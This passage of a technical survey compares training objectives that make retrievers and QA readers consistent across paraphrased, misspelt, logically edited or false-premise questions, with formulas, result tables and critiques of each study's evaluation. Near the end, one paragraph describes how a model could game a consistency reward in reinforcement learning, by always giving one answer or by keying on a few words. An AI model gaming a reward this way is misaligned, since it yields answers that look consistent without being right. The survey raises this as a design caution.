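Machine-made edits cost almost nothing once the generator exists, so the budget argument is stronger for them. Khashabi and colleagues also tested the case where edits are free. With 1,000 originals, accuracy kept rising as each group grew from one question to four. But people had checked those edits, whereas about a quarter of RGF's were faulty. To get equally clean data, a developer would have to pay someone to check each edit and discard the bad ones, at about 1.3 checks for every question kept.

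## Training objectives that reward consistency

When developers only add edited examples to the training data, the model has to infer how each edit relates to the original. They can specify the relation directly by changing the loss, the number that training minimizes. An added term can raise the loss when the model treats two rewordings of a question differently, or when it treats two different questions as the same.

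### Comparing questions with each other

DPR's ordinary loss compares a question q only with passages. If p⁺ is a passage that answers q and each pᵢ⁻ is one that doesn't, the loss is

L_QP = −log [exp(s(q, p⁺)) ÷ (exp(s(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q, pᵢ⁻)))]

where s is the dot product of two vectors. The fraction is the probability the retriever gives to the right passage, so the loss approaches zero as that passage pulls ahead of the others. Zhang and colleagues added a second term, L_QQ, which compares questions with each other, and a weight λ:

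L = L_QP + λ L_QQ

For each training question, they needed a paraphrase q⁺ and an MEQ q⁻. They made paraphrases by translating the question into another language and back. The MEQs came from PAQ, a collection of machine-written questions, each linked to a Wikipedia passage. They tried three versions of L_QQ:

- InfoNCE has the same form as L_QP, with q⁺ in place of the right passage. The wrong questions are the MEQ and other questions from the same training batch.
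- Triplet loss is max(0, α − s(q, q⁺) + s(q, q⁻)), which is positive until the paraphrase leads the MEQ by a margin α.
- Dot-product loss is just s(q, q⁻). It pushes the MEQ away and ignores the paraphrase.

Suppose q asks where *Pet Sematary 2* was filmed and q⁻ asks about the first film. The right passage scores 4, a single wrong passage scores 2, and the paraphrase has a similarity of 5 to q. The table shows what happens when the MEQ's similarity to q falls from 5 to 3, using made-up scores but the two values of λ that Zhang and colleagues chose:

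| | MEQ similarity 5 | MEQ similarity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L_QP | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| InfoNCE (one wrong question) | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Triplet (α = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Dot product | 5 | 3 |
| Combined loss, InfoNCE, λ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Combined loss, dot product, λ = 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

L_QP, the ordinary loss, doesn't change, so it doesn't train DPR to separate the two films. Once the MEQ is far enough away, InfoNCE pushes it less and triplet loss stops pushing it. The dot-product version keeps pushing with the same force, which may be why it needed such a small weight.

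The experiment had two controls, one with about 33,000 random PAQ questions and one with the same number of MEQs but no L_QQ. The table gives results for the smaller DPR, in per cent:

| Added to training | NQ, Recall@20 | MEQ-AmbigQA, Recall@20 | MEQ-GPT, Recall@20 | MEQ-AmbigQA, EM with 5 passages | MEQ-GPT, EM with 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 19.7 | 25.8 |
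| Random questions | 81.6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 19.1 | 25.4 |
| MEQs | 81.3 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| MEQs and L_QQ | 81.9 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 21.8 | 26.7 |

Adding MEQs as ordinary examples lowered all four scores on the edited questions. With L_QQ, Recall@20 on MEQ-GPT rose from 73.2% to 74.4% and EM from 25.8% to 26.7%, with no loss on NQ. The EM gain is about 21 of 2,293 questions. The larger DPR gained more, rising from 24.6% to 27.6%.

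These gains are probably somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues used the contrast sets to choose each model's checkpoint. The method with L_QQ also had three versions and a weight to tune, and the published scores come from the best setting. The training MEQs also passed the same filters as the test questions, although different systems wrote them.

The retrieval and EM scores come from the dot-product version. They support pushing MEQs away, but don't measure the value of drawing paraphrases together.

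### Teaching a retriever to see past typos

For misspelt questions, the aim is the opposite, to make two different strings of letters lead to the same passages. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, traced the problem to the way BERT splits words into pieces, which a typo can change, as with "Blankney" earlier. They replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds a single vector for each word from its letters, and introduced a training method called Self-Teaching:

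1. A program adds a typo to a training question.
2. The retriever scores the same candidate passages for the clean and the misspelt question, and converts each set of scores into probabilities, P for the clean question and P′ for the misspelt one.
3. Training adds a penalty for the difference between them:

L = L_QP + Σ P′(p) log (P′(p) ÷ P(p))

Suppose the clean question gives two passages probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the misspelt question gives them 50% and 50%, the penalty is 0.51; if it gives them 80% and 20%, the penalty is only 0.04. Zhuang and Zuccon treat the clean question's probabilities as a fixed target, so that training improves the misspelt ranking without making the clean one more like it. The penalty is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match, even if both favour the wrong passage, so L_QP is still needed to train the retriever to pick the right one.

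The table gives MRR@10 scores on MS MARCO. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average over queries.

| Retriever and training | Clean questions | Misspelt questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 |
| BERT, misspelt examples added | 0.325 | 0.215 |
| BERT, Self-Teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.327 | 0.159 |
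| CharacterBERT, misspelt examples added | 0.331 | 0.251 |
| CharacterBERT, Self-Teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 |

Most of the improvement came from training on misspelt questions, and the new loss added only 0.012 or 0.013. In the MEQ experiment, by contrast, extra examples alone didn't help. A likely reason for the difference is that a misspelt question has the same right passage as the original, so the ordinary loss already draws the two together, but it has no term that separates a question from its MEQ.

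Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, argued that a retriever should also distinguish each misspelt question from other people's questions. Their loss ranks passages for each question, as before, but also ranks the questions in the batch for each passage, with the aim of placing the passage's own question first. A matching penalty applies when typos change this second ranking.

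With BERT, their method scored 0.260 on misspelt MS MARCO questions, compared with 0.237 for Self-Teaching in the same experiment. It used 40 misspellings of each question. With only one, it scored 0.251, so the new loss accounts for 0.014 of the gain and the extra misspellings for 0.009.

Their ablation, which removed one term at a time, helps show whether training a retriever to treat versions of the same question alike conflicts with training it to tell different questions apart. Without the term that teaches a passage to pick out its question, the score on misspelt questions fell from 0.260 to 0.251, while the score on clean ones hardly changed. Learning to tell questions apart therefore made the retriever more robust to typos. When questions are further apart in vector space, a typo that shifts one slightly is less likely to move it close to another.

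Training and test typos in MS MARCO came from the same five programs, such as one that swaps neighbouring letters. Zhuang and Zuccon therefore also collected DL-typo, which contains 60 real misspelt searches with corrections. On these, CharacterBERT's nDCG@10 was 0.529 with the method of Tasawong and colleagues and 0.469 with Self-Teaching, so the advantage carried over to real typos. The test isn't fully independent, though, because Zhuang and Zuccon picked the searches to cover the kinds of error their programs make, which leaves out phonetic spellings and other mistakes that change several letters.

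### Logical rules for readers

Some edits to a question change its correct answer in a predictable way. In QuaRel, a set of multiple-choice questions about physical comparisons, one question is whether the sun would appear larger from Earth or Mercury. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" changes the answer from Mercury to Earth. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) used such edits to create new training questions, by swapping a word for its opposite or by adding or removing "not".

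A second rule links causes and effects. If a tsunami makes wood moister and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering. Applying this rule produced new questions for WIQA, a dataset whose answers are "more", "less" and "no effect".

For a question q with correct answer a, and its opposite q′ with correct answer a′, the added term is

L_sym = |log p(a | q) − log p(a′ | q′)|

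If the reader gives "Mercury" a probability of 90% for the first question and "Earth" 30% for the second, the term is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1.10. If both probabilities were 10%, the term would be zero, although the reader would be wrong both times. Asai and Hajishirzi kept the ordinary loss and added the term only after the first part of training, when the reader's answers had become more accurate.

They trained RoBERTa and measured violations, the share of examples that broke the rules. All figures are percentages. The scores are test accuracy for WIQA and QuaRel, and development F1 for comparison questions from HotpotQA.

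| Training | WIQA score | Violations | QuaRel score | Violations | HotpotQA score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 77.5 | 12.0 | 80.0 | 19.2 | 75.5 | 65.2 |
| New questions added | 78.3 | 6.0 | 84.7 | 13.3 | 78.0 | 6.3 |
| New questions and consistency term | 78.5 | 5.8 | 85.0 | 10.3 | 76.9 | 7.2 |

The original reader was severely overstable on HotpotQA, often giving the same person as the answer whether the question asked who had more or less of something. Adding the opposite questions to the training data removed most of these violations. The consistency term reduced violations further on QuaRel, had little effect on WIQA and made both HotpotQA figures slightly worse.

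The logical rules had more effect on WIQA than ordinary rewording. When Asai and Hajishirzi replaced words with synonyms instead, violations stayed at about 12%. They conclude that ordinary rewording gives no notable improvement, but on QuaRel's development questions, synonyms cut violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, close to the 13.5% achieved with logical rules.

The questions used to count violations follow the same rules as the training questions, so a reader could do well on them by learning to switch its answer whenever a question contains "not". The higher scores on the ordinary questions are better evidence of a real improvement. The method also needs questions with a clear opposite, and the Moon question has none.

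### Using good passages and ignoring bad ones

A reader model must also learn which changes to its passages should affect the answer. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 NQ questions, each with one passage that was equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. They used the ordinary loss, which doesn't compare the model's answers to the same question across different passages, so the model had to learn from the mixture of passages alone that it should ignore some of them.

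Given a random passage, the reader model can produce the right answer only from memory. If it hasn't memorized the answer, training on such an example teaches it to guess. To limit this, Yoran and colleagues left out questions that an older GPT-3 model couldn't answer, though Llama may not have memorized the same facts.

The table compares readers trained with different passages, showing EM on NQ in per cent:

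| Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Random passage | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

A reader trained and tested without passages scored 34.1%, so random passages barely lowered the score of the reader trained on the mixture. A reader that ignored every passage would also have passed the random test, but this one kept nearly all the benefit of good passages.

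Yoran and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require training the reader. A smaller model checks whether the passage supports the answer, and if the passage doesn't, the system answers from memory. For one version of the untrained Llama, EM rose from 22.0% to 29.4% with random passages but fell from 40.6% to 37.0% with top results, because the check also rejected useful passages.

The same procedure produced the low-ranked and random passages for both training and testing. Results were less clear when Yoran and colleagues trained on two multi-hop datasets and tested on two others. On Bamboogle, training on the mixture gave 43.6% F1 with random passages, compared with 38.4% for training on top results only. But the original Llama, prompted without passages, reached 47.4%. On Fermi, which asks for rough estimates, the differences were small and the mixture had no consistent advantage.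 The two test sets have only 120 and 286 questions.

### Passages that withstand a mistaken question

Users sometimes put a false belief into their question, and a retriever may then find passages that share it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trained a reranker called the Evidence Critic to favour passages that lead to the right answer anyway. They used three perturbations, all meant to preserve the answer:

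| Perturbation | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting? |
| Confirmation bias | How tall is Mount Everest? | As the shortest peak in the entire Himalayan range, how tall is Mount Everest? |
| Distraction | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | The same question, followed by a sentence about the eyes of the mantis shrimp |

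The training has four steps.

1. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, writes five altered versions of each of about 10,000 NQ questions.
2. Contriever retrieves passages for the clean question and for every altered version.
3. A teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answers all five versions with each passage. The passage's robustness score is the share it gets right, so a passage that leads to the right answer four times out of five scores 0.8.
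4. The critic sees an altered question with one passage that scored above zero and ten that scored zero. It learns to rank them and to predict their scores.

The loss in the last step has two parts. One compares all eleven passages and penalises the critic for ranking the wrong ones highly. The other brings each predicted score close to the measured one, so the system can decline to answer if even its best passage scores too low.

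To test the method, Liu, Yan and colleagues built Biased-NQ by applying one perturbation to each of the 3,610 NQ test questions, using the three kinds equally often. Qwen3-8B answered the questions from the reranked passages, and GPT-5 judged the answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TruthfulQA is an existing set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Ranking method | NQ | Biased-NQ | TruthfulQA |
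|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | 45.8 | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Reranker trained on MS MARCO | 46.1 | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Reranker trained on altered questions | 54.3 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5 | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| Evidence Critic | 53.9 | 52.6 | 47.0 |

The critic beat the MS MARCO reranker by 11.7 points on Biased-NQ, but also by 7.8 points on unaltered NQ. Up to two-thirds of the gain may therefore come from better ranking in general, as expected of a model trained on NQ questions. The drop from NQ to Biased-NQ was 5.2 points for the reranker and 1.3 for the critic.

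The reranker that was trained on altered questions learned from labels marking single passages as right or wrong. The critic scored 4.6 points higher, which is the best estimate of what the new objective adds, but the two models may have differed in other ways. Liu, Yan and colleagues say both that the models had the same training data and that the training sets are comparable in size only when the critic uses one altered version of each question instead of five. They report that the critic still scored higher with one version. They also describe the standard reranker as BERT-large in one place and as DeBERTa-v3, the critic's stronger base model, in another.

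Liu, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write the altered test questions and Qwen3-32B the altered training questions, which prevents the critic from relying on one model's phrasing. But both models followed the same three templates. When the critic was trained without false-premise questions, its accuracy on them fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. When it was trained without confirmation-bias questions, its accuracy on those fell from 53.5% to 45.2%. Training on two kinds of mistaken question therefore didn't prepare the critic well for a third. On TruthfulQA, which doesn't use the templates, the critic beat the reranker trained on altered questions by only 1.2 points.

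The predicted scores were useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system declined the 20% of Biased-NQ questions with the least certain predictions, accuracy rose from 52.6% on all questions to 62.0% on the rest, so it would have answered only about 15% of the declined questions correctly.

### When sameness and difference conflict

A system can earn a reward for consistency by ignoring details that matter. Programs that generate typos don't distinguish names from other words, so they can turn "Iran" into "Iraq" by changing one letter. Self-Teaching on that pair would train the retriever to find the same passages for both countries. Random typos seldom produce another real name, so they probably do little damage this way. Machine-made paraphrases could do more, since a rewriting model can easily drop a date or a condition.

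Rewarding a retriever for telling similar questions apart carries the opposite risk. If training questions that differ only in "start" and "stop" always count as different, the retriever should learn that this distinction matters. But it may also learn that any one-word change makes a new question, and then fail when a synonym leaves the meaning unchanged.

The two goals don't contradict each other mathematically. For question q, a dense retriever ranks passage A above passage B when

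E_Q(q) · (E_P(A) − E_P(B)) > 0

A rewording should leave the sign of this product unchanged, while an edit that changes the answer should reverse it if passage A answers only the original question and passage B only the new one. The reversal depends on whether the question's vector moves in the direction that separates the two passages. Making the two questions' vectors nearly identical leaves little room for a reversal, and pushing them apart in some other direction makes the questions less similar without improving the ranking. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that less overlap between retrieved passages didn't always mean better retrieval.

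The same tension arises if developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward were the share of paraphrases that receive matching answers, a model that always answers "Paris" would earn the full reward, just as it would do well on scores that only compare answers with each other. Requiring the matching answer to be correct prevents this, but a model can still earn the full reward on a training question by tying its answer to a few keywords. Developers could discourage that by rewarding contrast consistency instead and including in every group an edit that changes the correct answer.

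Two of the retrieval studies tested both whether equivalent questions are close together and whether different questions are further apart, but only by comparing question vectors. Zhang and colleagues had InstructGPT write new paraphrases, then measured how often an original question was closer to its paraphrase than to its MEQ. Training with L_QQ raised this rate, and InfoNCE gave the highest rate. Tasawong and colleagues compared the similarity between clean and misspelt questions with the similarity between neighbouring questions, and found that their method separated the two most clearly. However, their neighbouring questions are other searches, not one-word edits that change the answer.

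Neither study reports how its improved retriever performs on the other's test. Running misspelt and paraphrased questions through the DPR trained with L_QQ would show whether it had become oversensitive, and the MEQs would show whether a typo-trained retriever had become overstable. The Evidence Critic needs a similar check, because all three of its perturbations preserve the answer. Changing "painted" to "stole" in the Mona Lisa question makes Vincenzo Peruggia the correct answer, but a reranker trained to ignore small changes in wording might still rank a passage about Leonardo first.
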